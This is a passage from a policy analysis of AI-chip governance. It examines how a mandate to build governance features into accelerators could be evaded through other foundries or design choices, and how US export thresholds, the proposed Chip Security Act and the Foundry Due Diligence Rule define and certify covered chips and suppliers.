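The few public examples are consistent with this, but none is a clean test. Tesla is having both TSMC and Samsung make its AI5 accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung and TSMC* quotes Elon Musk as saying that the versions differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", and that the software should work identically on both. The Samsung version apparently taped out several months after TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*. But Tesla had help from both foundries, and both have leading-edge processes.

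Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer, had a harder time. Jon Peddie Research's *Chinese GPU IPOs* says that the company's addition to the Entity List in October 2023 cut it off from foreign foundries such as TSMC. Its S5000 chip entered mass production in 2025, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Chinese AI Chip Firms See Big Sales Growth After US Export Curbs* (2026). The company was probably also designing a new chip during those roughly two years, in which case simply porting an existing design would take less time.

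Each chip may also cost more to make. TechPowerUp reports a forecast that SMIC's 5-nanometre chips would be up to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's because SMIC has to use older lithography machines, and mentions low yields as a further risk. The forecast is only weak evidence of SMIC's current costs.

### Dependence on design software

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together have more than 85 percent of the market for chip-design software, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Most customers now rent the software for a fixed term and lose access when they stop paying. Foundries also specify which programs a customer must use for the final checks before tape-out. In principle, governments could therefore obstruct a port without controlling the foundry.

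Washington tried something similar in late May 2025, when it required the three firms to obtain licences to supply China, according to TrendForce's *China's EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025). Washington lifted the requirement in July, too soon to show whether Chinese designers could have managed without the software. TrendForce's figure of just over 10 percent self-sufficiency suggests that many would have struggled.

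This leverage may be shrinking. Synopsys's revenue in China fell 22 percent in its 2025 financial year, excluding a newly acquired company, while Chinese suppliers gained customers at mature nodes. Synopsys's managers told investors that companies they can't sell to are turning to local alternatives. A software ban would hurt a designer porting a leading-edge chip more than one who can accept an older process.

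### Tying the chip to its feature

One defence is to make the feature part of something the chip needs, as Petrie's security blocks do. No working prototype exists, so there is no record of how well the idea withstands attack. Scattering the feature across the chip would probably make it much harder to remove for someone who had stolen only a layout, but would do little to stop the designer, who knows what each block is for and has the RTL for a chip without the feature.

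Logic locking is an older idea with a much longer record. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) defines it as adding logic with key inputs, so that the circuit behaves correctly only when it receives a secret key. In the simplest version, the designer puts an extra gate on a wire carrying a signal $s$ and feeds it one bit $k$ of the key:

$$\text{output} = s \oplus k$$

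If the correct key bit is 0, supplying a 0 leaves the signal unchanged, while supplying a 1 inverts it and corrupts whatever depends on it. With 128 such bits there are $2^{128}$ possible keys, too many to try one by one.

Locking could help a mandate by preventing a certified foundry from using good dies that it kept for itself by understating its yield, as long as somebody else held the keys. But the research gives little reason to rely on locking. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and concludes that researchers have found significant weaknesses in most locking schemes.

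Karn and colleagues propose a replacement that encrypts the description of the circuit. In their tests, attempts to guess the key mostly did little better than chance, though some larger circuits held up less well. They assumed that the attacker has the protected design but no working chip, and left the harder case, where the attacker has both, for future work. That case is the realistic one for accelerators, because anyone who steals the design of a chip that sells in the millions can probably buy one.

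These test circuits are also much smaller than an accelerator. The largest has 10,696 gates and the smallest 182. At four transistors per gate, the H100 would have the equivalent of 20 billion gates, almost two million times as many as the largest. That ratio exaggerates the difference in complexity, since much of an accelerator is memory and repeated arithmetic units. Still, a weakness in a small circuit shows only that a scheme can fail, not how difficult it would be to attack a whole accelerator or how much overhead the protection would add to the design. One older scheme in the comparison increased the delay along the circuits' slowest paths by an average of 472 percent, which no accelerator designer would accept.

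Split manufacturing hides part of a chip's design from the advanced foundry that makes its transistors and lowest layers of wiring. A second, trusted foundry adds the upper layers. Perez and Pagliarini trace the idea to a white paper that two American universities sent to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in about 2006. It works as a manufacturing method. In one experiment, GlobalFoundries in Singapore made the lower part of several 130-nanometre test chips and IBM in Vermont completed them. Successful demonstrations reportedly had almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5 percent.

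It is less clear whether this protects the design. Perez and Pagliarini found that some researchers could reconstruct the hidden connections almost perfectly while others had little success. They also found that the results were hard to compare because the test circuits and measures differed. Few groups had made real chips. Foundries also rarely cooperate, and for a modern accelerator, TSMC would have to hand partly finished wafers to a plant that could match its wiring.

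Both techniques also assume that the designer is honest. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) states this for split manufacturing, where the designer is trustworthy and the foundry is not. Under a manufacturing mandate, the designer may be the one trying to evade it. Perez and Pagliarini accept that splitting offers no security against someone who has the complete netlist, and the designer always has it.

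A better defence against the designer might be to withhold part of the chip. Some vendors of licensed blocks already give their customers only an outline of the block, and the foundry inserts the real layout. A mandate could require vendors to put the governance feature inside an essential block, such as the memory interface, and to supply the layout only to certified foundries. The designer would then have to replace the whole block to make the chip elsewhere. This is speculative, and a designer as capable as Huawei could probably design its own block.

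### How much coverage the move would cost

Manufacturing capacity probably limits the damage more than any of these protections do. A stripped-down Nvidia design at SMIC would need wafers that could otherwise have become Ascends, and those would have been uncovered anyway. Suppose that uncertified foundries make 15 percent of new computing power, and half of their wafers switch to a stolen design. If it gets the same computing power from each wafer as the Ascend, the uncovered share stays at 15 percent. If it gets 30 percent more, the share rises to about 17 percent. (These numbers are again invented.)

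The loss would be much larger if a leading foundry stayed outside the mandate. Samsung and Intel have advanced processes and access to all the usual design software, so moving a design to either would take far less redesign than moving it to SMIC. Getting both companies to accept certification would therefore do more to prevent this kind of escape than locking the logic.

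## Which chips count as covered

The number of chips that fall outside a manufacturing mandate's legal definition depends on where the definition sets its limits. The closest precedent is US export control, where BIS has been revising a similar definition since October 2022. The rules give the exact limits, but we can learn more about how well the definitions worked from the chips that companies designed to fit just below those limits.

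### How US rules measure a chip

BIS's main measure is total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed, $R$, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, $b$, of the operation:

$$\text{TPP} = R \times b$$

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is $1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$. At 16 bits it is half as fast and gets almost the same score. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers.

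The second measure is performance density:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{area of the logic dies in mm}^2}$$

The area includes only dies made on process nodes with non-planar transistors, roughly 16 nanometres and below. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4.

Since October 2023, entry 3A090 of the US control list has put a data-centre chip in its strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second category, with lighter rules, covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. The density test is meant to catch small, fast chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one.

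| Chip | Speed × bit length | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | strictest category |
| A800 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | strictest category |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | below both categories |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 | unpublished | unknown | strictest category, on TPP alone |

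The Ascend figure is the speed Huawei announced in September 2025 for a chip due in early 2026. Huawei hasn't published the die area, but that doesn't change the result because the TPP is well above 4,800. The H20 is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density is slightly below 3.2.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, controlled a chip only if it reached 4,800 on the same speed measure and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia reduced its connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then made the same change to the H100 and called it the H800. The rule did not cover either modified chip, although both could calculate as fast as the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek was still able to train its V3 model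 on 2,048 H800s despite the slower connection.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density. The revised rule covered the A800 and H800, as well as data-centre cards such as the L40S, whose connections had been too slow to meet the old test. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but the same 900-gigabyte-per-second connection and faster memory, at 4 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. When a language model generates text, the chip often spends more time reading the model from memory than doing arithmetic, so an H20 can keep up with an H100 on some of this work. The revised rule did not cover the H20 because neither of its measures includes memory.

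In April 2025, after Nvidia had been selling the H20 for about a year, BIS reacted with a letter requiring the company to get a licence for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. The government relented that summer, and in January 2026 it also allowed case-by-case licences for faster chips, up to a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has faster memory, fits within both limits. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, Faisal reports, but it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

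This history probably overstates how many chips companies would design to avoid a mandate. Missing an export limit by a few points could open up a market worth billions of dollars, whereas a chip above a mandate's limit could still go on sale, just with the feature. Most buyers wouldn't accept a much slower chip to avoid a meter that costs them a few percent of performance. Some would, though. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, so an accelerator with a compulsory American feature might be hard to sell there. A mandate should at least measure memory speed as well as arithmetic, and its authors should expect to revise the limits often. (BIS also gives foundries a transistor-count test, since they often can't check a customer's TPP themselves.)

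### What the Chip Security Act would cover

The proposed Chip Security Act takes its definition of covered chips from the export rules. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the defence bill in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It covers chips under 3A090, computers that contain them, related security products and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It excludes CPUs, chips that mainly route network traffic, and any chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Because the definition refers to the control list, BIS could change which chips need tracking by changing the list. An H20 would need tracking only if the Commerce Department decided it was similar enough to a listed chip.

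Commerce could choose among several security mechanisms and vary them by region or company. The simplest is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site. In another, an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, or another organisation Commerce considers reliable, signs a statement that all the chips are accounted for. In the third, software or firmware checks the chips' location using signals from a trusted server. Commerce could also accept other methods that gave strong enough evidence that nobody had diverted the chips.

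An H100 in an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia could therefore comply with the act without carrying any governance feature. It would count as tracked but add nothing to coverage. Rehman also notes that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived.

The June text also confirms that the act would not be a manufacturing mandate. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or any action by a foundry that didn't design the chip. The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, so they would not cover the largest national stock of accelerators even if every exporter complied.

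Chips made and used in China fall outside the act for a different reason. The act applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. Huawei doesn't export an Ascend from the United States when it sells one in Shenzhen. The United States does claim authority over some foreign products made with American technology, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could breach its rules. A lawyer might therefore argue that the sale is a transfer the act covers. Even if that argument succeeded, Huawei's chips would not get a tracking mechanism, because Huawei has no reason to cooperate and American auditors can't enter its customers' data centres.

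The act's waiver takes this gap into account. Commerce may suspend the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its other export powers haven't dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that the act doesn't cover. If Huawei exported large numbers of untracked Ascends, Nvidia could ask for relief by arguing that its customers had an alternative. If Commerce agreed, Nvidia's chips would no longer have to comply, and the coverage gap would grow beyond the Ascends themselves.

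### Deadlines and objections

Commerce would have 210 days to report which mechanisms it planned to require, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. It would then have until the second anniversary of enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. If the act became law in late December 2026, the first requirements would be due in December 2027 and the stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030.

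Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Rehman found that the original, from May 2025, allowed 180 days for the first requirements and made stronger mechanisms compulsory if Commerce judged them appropriate. By March 2026, the deadline was a year and the stronger mechanisms were optional. The March text still required companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm, but under the June text the final rule only "may include" such a requirement.

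The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that tracking is untested and possibly infeasible applies mainly to location checks, since companies already know how to count chips and sign statements. Even for location checks, Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private view makes the complaint less convincing. The account isn't conclusive, because Foster is a cosponsor of the act and, according to Newsroom America, Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing. They also made the remark in technical discussions, which doesn't mean the company agreed to track every chip at its own expense. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, much closer to a licence lock, that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

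Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that tracking could make exports easier as well as safer. The bill's text, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, suggests that better detection of smuggling would allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries, which gives Nvidia a reason to accept the act.

### The act's progress in the defence bill

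Sponsors attached the act to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The act could still be dropped from the bill. In December 2025, lawmakers left a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the previous defence bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

This year's attempt has gone further. By July, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures proposed for the Senate's version, along with a temporary ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and a bill to restrict chipmaking equipment. An account from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes significant tech industry opposition to all three, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports China's objections. The Senate bill stalled that month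 for other reasons, mainly Democratic opposition to the Iran war and to the bill's cost. Senator Tim Scott's approval on 3 December removed the last known obstacle to including the chip measures.

The text of the combined bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), the bill would refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in China and other countries of concern. It would also limit shipments of certain chips to China to half the volume supplied to customers for use in the United States. RIA Novosti's short summary doesn't mention tracking, so it is unclear from the summary whether negotiators kept the Chip Security Act in the final bill, though Scott's approval suggests that they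 did. Congress had not yet voted on the bill as of 9 December.

### Counting clusters instead of chips

Proposed treaties usually start from what someone could do with a group of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that an agreement can limit the total number of operations or the speed, and must then specify which types of chip to track.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), the strictest well-known draft, covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast enough links, or work together on a task. Owners would have to move covered clusters into monitored facilities. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets a far higher limit of $10^{20}$ operations per second for running an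 AI system, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Depending on the threshold, a definition in H100-equivalents can therefore cover nearly every serious AI user or only a handful of companies.

Suppose that somebody owns 160 H100s. Their combined TPP is

$$160 \times 15{,}832 \approx 2.53\ \text{million}.$$

About 1,070 H20s have the same total, because $2.53\ \text{million} / 2{,}368 \approx 1{,}070$. A limit of 4,800 TPP per chip and a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster treat this computing power very differently:

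| Arrangement | Per-chip limit | Per-cluster limit |
|---|---|---|
| 160 H100s in one building | all covered | all covered |
| 1,070 H20s in one building | none covered | all covered |
| 160 H100s in 20 distant, unconnected servers | all covered | none covered |

The per-cluster limit is closer to what a treaty is meant to control. In the third row, the owner has no large cluster yet but could assemble one by moving the servers into the same building.

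A factory can't apply a per-cluster limit because it doesn't know where its chips will end up. A manufacturing mandate therefore needs a per-chip limit, low enough that a buyer can't easily build a covered cluster from exempt chips. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000. With a per-chip limit of 4,800, a buyer could reach that total with 53 chips just below the limit. With a limit of 1,600, the buyer would need 159, and the extra hardware would make the cluster more expensive and easier to notice. TPP measures only peak speed, so these counts don't show how much useful work such a cluster could do. A low per-chip limit for factories combined with a per-cluster limit for inspectors would probably work best.

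### Gaming GPUs, inference chips, CPUs and chips already sold

A low per-chip limit would include many products that nobody bought for frontier AI, and gaming GPUs are the most awkward case. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, a third of the H100's, so 48 of them match Scher and colleagues' limit. Nvidia's version for China, the RTX 4090 D, has a TPP of about 4,710. A data-centre chip with the same TPP and performance density would fall in the strictest category, but 3A090 exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The exemption depends on the maker's intentions, but Chinese workshops have rebuilt 4090s with double the memory for use in servers.

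The main objections to covering gaming GPUs are cost and privacy. A mandate would put a meter or location check in millions of home computers to reach the few buyers who combine the cards on a large scale. These cards also have less memory than data-centre chips and slower connections to one another. A reasonable compromise would be to register large purchases and require the meter or location check only in the fastest models, but a buyer could still accumulate cards over time through many small orders.

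An exemption for inference-only chips, which run finished models, would be riskier, even though metering everyday use of existing models is less important for a treaty against large training runs. Companies now train many models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing the successful attempts, and generating those attempts is inference. The label is also easy to abuse if the exemption is based on marketing. Huawei markets the Ascend 950PR mainly for recommendation systems and the first stage of inference, so such an exemption could leave out a chip with half the H100's TPP. To qualify, a chip should have a physical limitation that makes training difficult, such as very slow connections to other chips.

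CPUs seem easier to exclude, and the Chip Security Act does so by name. But some recent server CPUs have their own circuits for AI arithmetic. Intel's largest Xeon 6 with such circuits has 128 cores, each able to perform 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle. At two billion cycles per second, it reaches about 262 trillion operations per second and a TPP of

$$262 \times 16 \approx 4{,}200,$$

which is higher than the H20's. In practice it is a much weaker AI chip, because its memory is several times slower. Almost every server also needs a CPU, so including them would extend the mandate to most of the computing industry for little benefit. A memory-speed test would exclude today's CPUs without giving a permanent exemption to anything that its maker calls one.

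Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming GPUs and CPUs out of their analysis and don't assess whether these chips could be used to violate a treaty. Of the eight proposals they compare, only Scher and colleagues' includes export controls on chips not made for AI. Leaving these chips out matters more as the treaty's limit falls. Assembling the equivalent of 100,000 H100s from gaming cards would probably attract attention, but 48 cards would fit in a small room.

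Chips already sold are the largest group that any mandate on new production would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Including chips already sold would make the treaty more useful from its first day, but it would also impose a new duty on people who bought them legally, and the owners with the most to hide would be the least likely to declare them. The Chip Security Act takes a middle course and would cover an older chip abroad only if somebody re-exported it or transferred it to a new user or use. This would be too slow for a treaty, because a large cluster can stay in one building with one owner for years.

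## What US approved lists for foundries and packagers have shown

A foundry can apply a legal definition only if it can tell whether a customer's chip meets the definition. In October 2024, a teardown revealed that TSMC had misjudged the chips in a very large order. Three months later, BIS issued a rule that separates approved chip designers and packagers from all others. The rule controls sales and doesn't require a governance feature, but it is the closest any government has come to certifying the makers of AI chips.

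### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, found a TSMC logic die in a Huawei Ascend 910B four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Such an examination can identify the manufacturer because each foundry's process produces transistors and wiring with characteristic shapes and sizes. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC told the US Commerce Department.

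The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told the think tank there were more than two million dies. A month later, Reuters quoted RAND researcher Lennart Heim's estimate of almost three million. Neither figure comes from published delivery records. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two of these dies and has about 80 percent of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. Two to three million dies would therefore be enough for 0.8 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, before packaging losses.

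In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, according to Reuters. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

The case is awkward for supporters of a mandate because TSMC is the foundry they would most want to certify. TSMC knew it was not allowed to supply Huawei and had a lot to lose by doing so, yet it apparently made millions of dies for Huawei without realising. An outside company exposed the problem with a single teardown of a finished product, but TSMC had already delivered the dies by then.

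### Presuming that a chip is controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or with non-planar transistors at any node. Companies had to comply from 31 January 2025.

When a foundry or packager wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip is in the strictest category of 3A090 and meant for data centres. It must then meet every licence requirement for that category unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

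- An approved or authorized designer provides a datasheet or similar statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are too low for the strictest category.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
- An approved packager packages the chip and makes the same attestation about transistors.

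BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, but also Boeing and the payments company Block. Nvidia's approval only means that TSMC can rely on Nvidia's datasheet. Nvidia would still need a licence to sell an H100 in China, because approval doesn't exempt a designer's chips from export controls.

"Authorized" is a temporary status for designers that BIS hasn't yet vetted. A designer qualifies if its headquarters are in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, if it isn't located in an arms-embargoed country or owned by a parent based in one, and if it agrees to let the foundry report on it. Under the original rule, a designer would have kept this status after 13 April 2026 only if it had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days after applying. Less than a week before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)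 moved it to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies on the last day would remain authorized until late June 2027.

The 24 approved packagers include ASE and Amkor, as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which are listed only as packagers. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out that BIS has no equivalent list of approved foundries. The rule is therefore a closer precedent for certifying packagers than foundries, and certifying foundries matters most if the feature is on the die.

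Companies that apply to either list must describe their ownership, their products and any links to governments or armed forces. They must also keep records and allow on-site reviews by US officials. A committee of several agencies considers their export history and their home country's export controls. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't apply, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

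### The transistor limits

The limit depends on the year of export and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Year of export | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025–2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The odd figure for 2028 is probably a drafting mistake, since the text allows 35 billion for exports completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for those in 2029 or later, but omits 2028. Under another paragraph, foundries must presume that chips *below* the limits are controlled, although BIS explained the rule the opposite way. A foundry's lawyers could work out what BIS meant, but a mandate requiring factories to refuse or equip chips based on such limits would need more careful drafting.

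To estimate the count, the foundry multiplies the area of each advanced logic die, $A_i$, by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, $\rho_i$, and adds up all the dies in the package:

$$N = \sum_i \rho_i A_i$$

TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so a single die reaches 30 billion at

$$\frac{30 \times 10^9}{91 \times 10^6} \approx 330\ \text{mm}^2.$$

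Counting all the dies in a package together prevents a customer from avoiding the limit by splitting a large chip into two smaller dies, but the customer could still put those dies in separate packages and connect them on a board.

Sophgo's order would probably have failed this test. The company is Chinese, so TSMC could not have relied on its datasheet. An Ascend 910B die measures about 665 square millimetres, which gives an estimate of 60 billion transistors. TSMC would have had to apply for a licence, and BIS could have asked what the chip was for.

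The area method overestimates most chips because designers rarely pack transistors as tightly as the process allows. For borderline cases, the rule therefore also lets a foundry or packager estimate the number from the layout file. This is more accurate but can let controlled chips through. Google's TPU v4, a 7-nanometre accelerator with HBM, has 22 billion transistors on a die of just under 600 square millimetres, according to a paper by Google's engineers. It performs 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

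$$\text{TPP} = 275 \times 16 = 4{,}400$$

and its performance density is at least 7.3. That puts it in the strictest category. The area method gives it more than 50 billion transistors, well over the limit, but a count from the layout could put it below 30 billion. (The layout count includes some inactive transistors, which would raise the figure somewhat.) Google is an approved designer, so this doesn't matter for the TPU itself, but an unknown customer could order a similar design. A mandate could avoid the problem by accepting only the area method from designers that nobody has vetted.

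### Why BIS chose to count transistors

Before 2025, BIS had given foundries a list of warning signs. One of them, from October 2023, was a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled performance, and the warning sign did not cover those orders.

BIS also found that foundries often can't tell what they are helping to make. A customer can order a die just below the warning level and pay another company to build it into a package that exceeds the performance limits. Even when a foundry does the packaging, its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and working out a chip's performance from that file is hard anyway. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also reports that foundries had struggled to detect false descriptions of customers' chips. BIS says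 the risk of such deception "is not hypothetical", though it doesn't mention Sophgo.

Process node and transistor count are easier to check. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can ask the packager how many dies went into the package. The packager has to answer honestly, so BIS wanted a list of packagers it trusted. A manufacturing mandate could use the same tests to decide which dies need the governance circuit, so that the foundry would not have to judge performance or guess the customer's plans. But a test based only on node and transistor count would include some large laptop and server processors. BIS deals with these by accepting datasheets from approved designers, which is riskier under a mandate because the designer may want to leave the circuit out.

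The rule still relies heavily on foundries knowing who their customers are. Foundries must answer 21 questions on a form about each authorized designer. Some questions, such as whether the designer has a website and whether its phone number matches the country of its address, would expose only a careless front company. Others are more probing, such as whether its senior managers overlap with those of a company on a US restricted list. Sophgo had real products and a public presence, so the simple questions might not have exposed it, but the question about Chinese ownership would have. A better-disguised company with headquarters in an allied country and no visible Chinese parent might pass, and its datasheet would then be enough.

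The same foundries must report every quarter on the chips they sell to authorized designers, including the number sold. This is similar to the production count that a mandate would need, but the reports leave out approved designers such as Nvidia and AMD, which account for most accelerators and which a mandate would have to include.

### Whether the rule still applied

The foundry rule's legal status became uncertain a few months after it took effect. BIS had issued it alongside the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) says it was unclear from then on which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid. The foundry rule's status was still in dispute in August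 2026.

The foundry rule had arguably lost much of its force. It requires foundries to presume that a chip is in the strictest category, but the worldwide licence requirement for that category came from the Diffusion Rule. Without that requirement, a foundry might have had to presume that a chip was controlled but not have needed a licence to send it to a packager in Malaysia, for example.

The argument that the rule had lapsed entirely is weaker. BIS published the rule separately from the Diffusion Rule, with its own lists and reporting duties, and the agency's May announcement was about the Diffusion Rule. BIS also extended the deadline for authorized designers in April 2026, which would have been pointless if the rule no longer applied.

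The episode matters for a mandate because foundries plan production years ahead. A company that doubts a rule will survive has a reason to delay spending on compliance. Under an export rule, that delay mostly postpones paperwork, but a designer that waits to see whether a mandate will last could miss a whole generation of chips.

### The November 2026 changes

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) settled the main question when it took effect on 19 November. It formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption for foundries and packagers, and it made the presumption harder to overcome. (It also restricts data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.)

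The fullest account of the foundry changes is 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. Some designers can no longer overcome the presumption with a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager, and can now do so only if they are themselves approved or authorized. The change affects designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as well as any designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, the country groups that BIS treats as national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo concerns.

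According to 이, the approved lists are meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI design into chips below the transistor limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. This is sensible because a transistor count describes only one package.

The effect on Chinese designers is probably severe. They can't be approved or authorized, so a foundry outside China now has to presume that any chip it makes for them at 16 nanometres or below is an AI chip for data centres, even a small one for a phone or a car. Their only option is a licence. Designers in Singapore or Malaysia can apply for approval, but they don't qualify for temporary authorized status because neither country is in the group BIS accepts for it, so they may have to wait for a decision before they can place an order without a licence.

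### Costs and small designers

The industry had asked BIS for clearer instructions, and a transistor limit is much clearer than a list of warning signs. The objections are about the work involved and who has to do it. 이 writes that the designers who relied on transistor counts were mainly small and medium-sized companies without approved status. The article also reports concern about lost business for Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers, which hold six of the 24 places on the approved list.

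BIS had a fairly good answer to the original objections. It said that designers in Taiwan and the allied countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and that most could continue without a licence. It gave the reporting duty to the few foundries that can make such chips, and promised that a failed application to join a list would not trigger a new licence requirement.

BIS's estimates of the burden on companies are less convincing. It expected 375 more licence applications a year, along with 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which seems too short for a foundry to investigate a customer's owners, managers and trading partners. The estimates also leave out the effect of delays. A start-up could lose its production slot while an application is pending, which could hurt it far more than the few hours spent on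 the form.

The November rule strengthens these objections for companies in the five added countries, because it removes the options that didn't depend on a decision by BIS. BIS replies that it needs oversight of companies in certain countries that use foundries elsewhere. That may justify checking those companies, but not slow decisions. Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to consider raising their concerns in the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

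A manufacturing mandate would cost small designers more than this, since they would have to prove who they are and add the feature to their chips. Larger companies could spread that work over many more chips. If the process were slow or expensive, some small designers would have a reason to use an uncertified foundry even though they had nothing to hide.

### Excluding a designer or equipping its chips

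The lists show that a government can sort the companies in a chip's supply chain and make leading foundries act on the result. There is much less evidence about how many forbidden orders the lists have stopped, because the foundries' reports go to BIS and an order that a front company never placed leaves no record.

BIS's approach also conflicts with the aims of a mandate. Export controls work when TSMC refuses a Chinese designer's order, because China then has less computing power, but a mandate would usually work better if TSMC accepted the order and put the required feature in the chip.

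Suppose the world makes 100 units of new computing power in a year. Certified foundries make 85 of them, including 5 for Chinese designers, and uncertified foundries make 15. (These numbers are invented.) If every chip from a certified foundry has a working feature, coverage is 85 percent. If the certified foundries refuse the Chinese orders and SMIC has no spare capacity, 80 of the remaining 95 units are covered, or 84 percent. If SMIC can expand and make those chips, coverage falls to 80 percent.

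The loss is small while SMIC is short of capacity, but it grows as SMIC expands. A treaty that included China could avoid the loss by letting Chinese designers use certified foundries on the same terms as everyone else. The US would have to give up part of its export controls to allow this, and it has been tightening them instead.

### Why the rule can't bind SMIC

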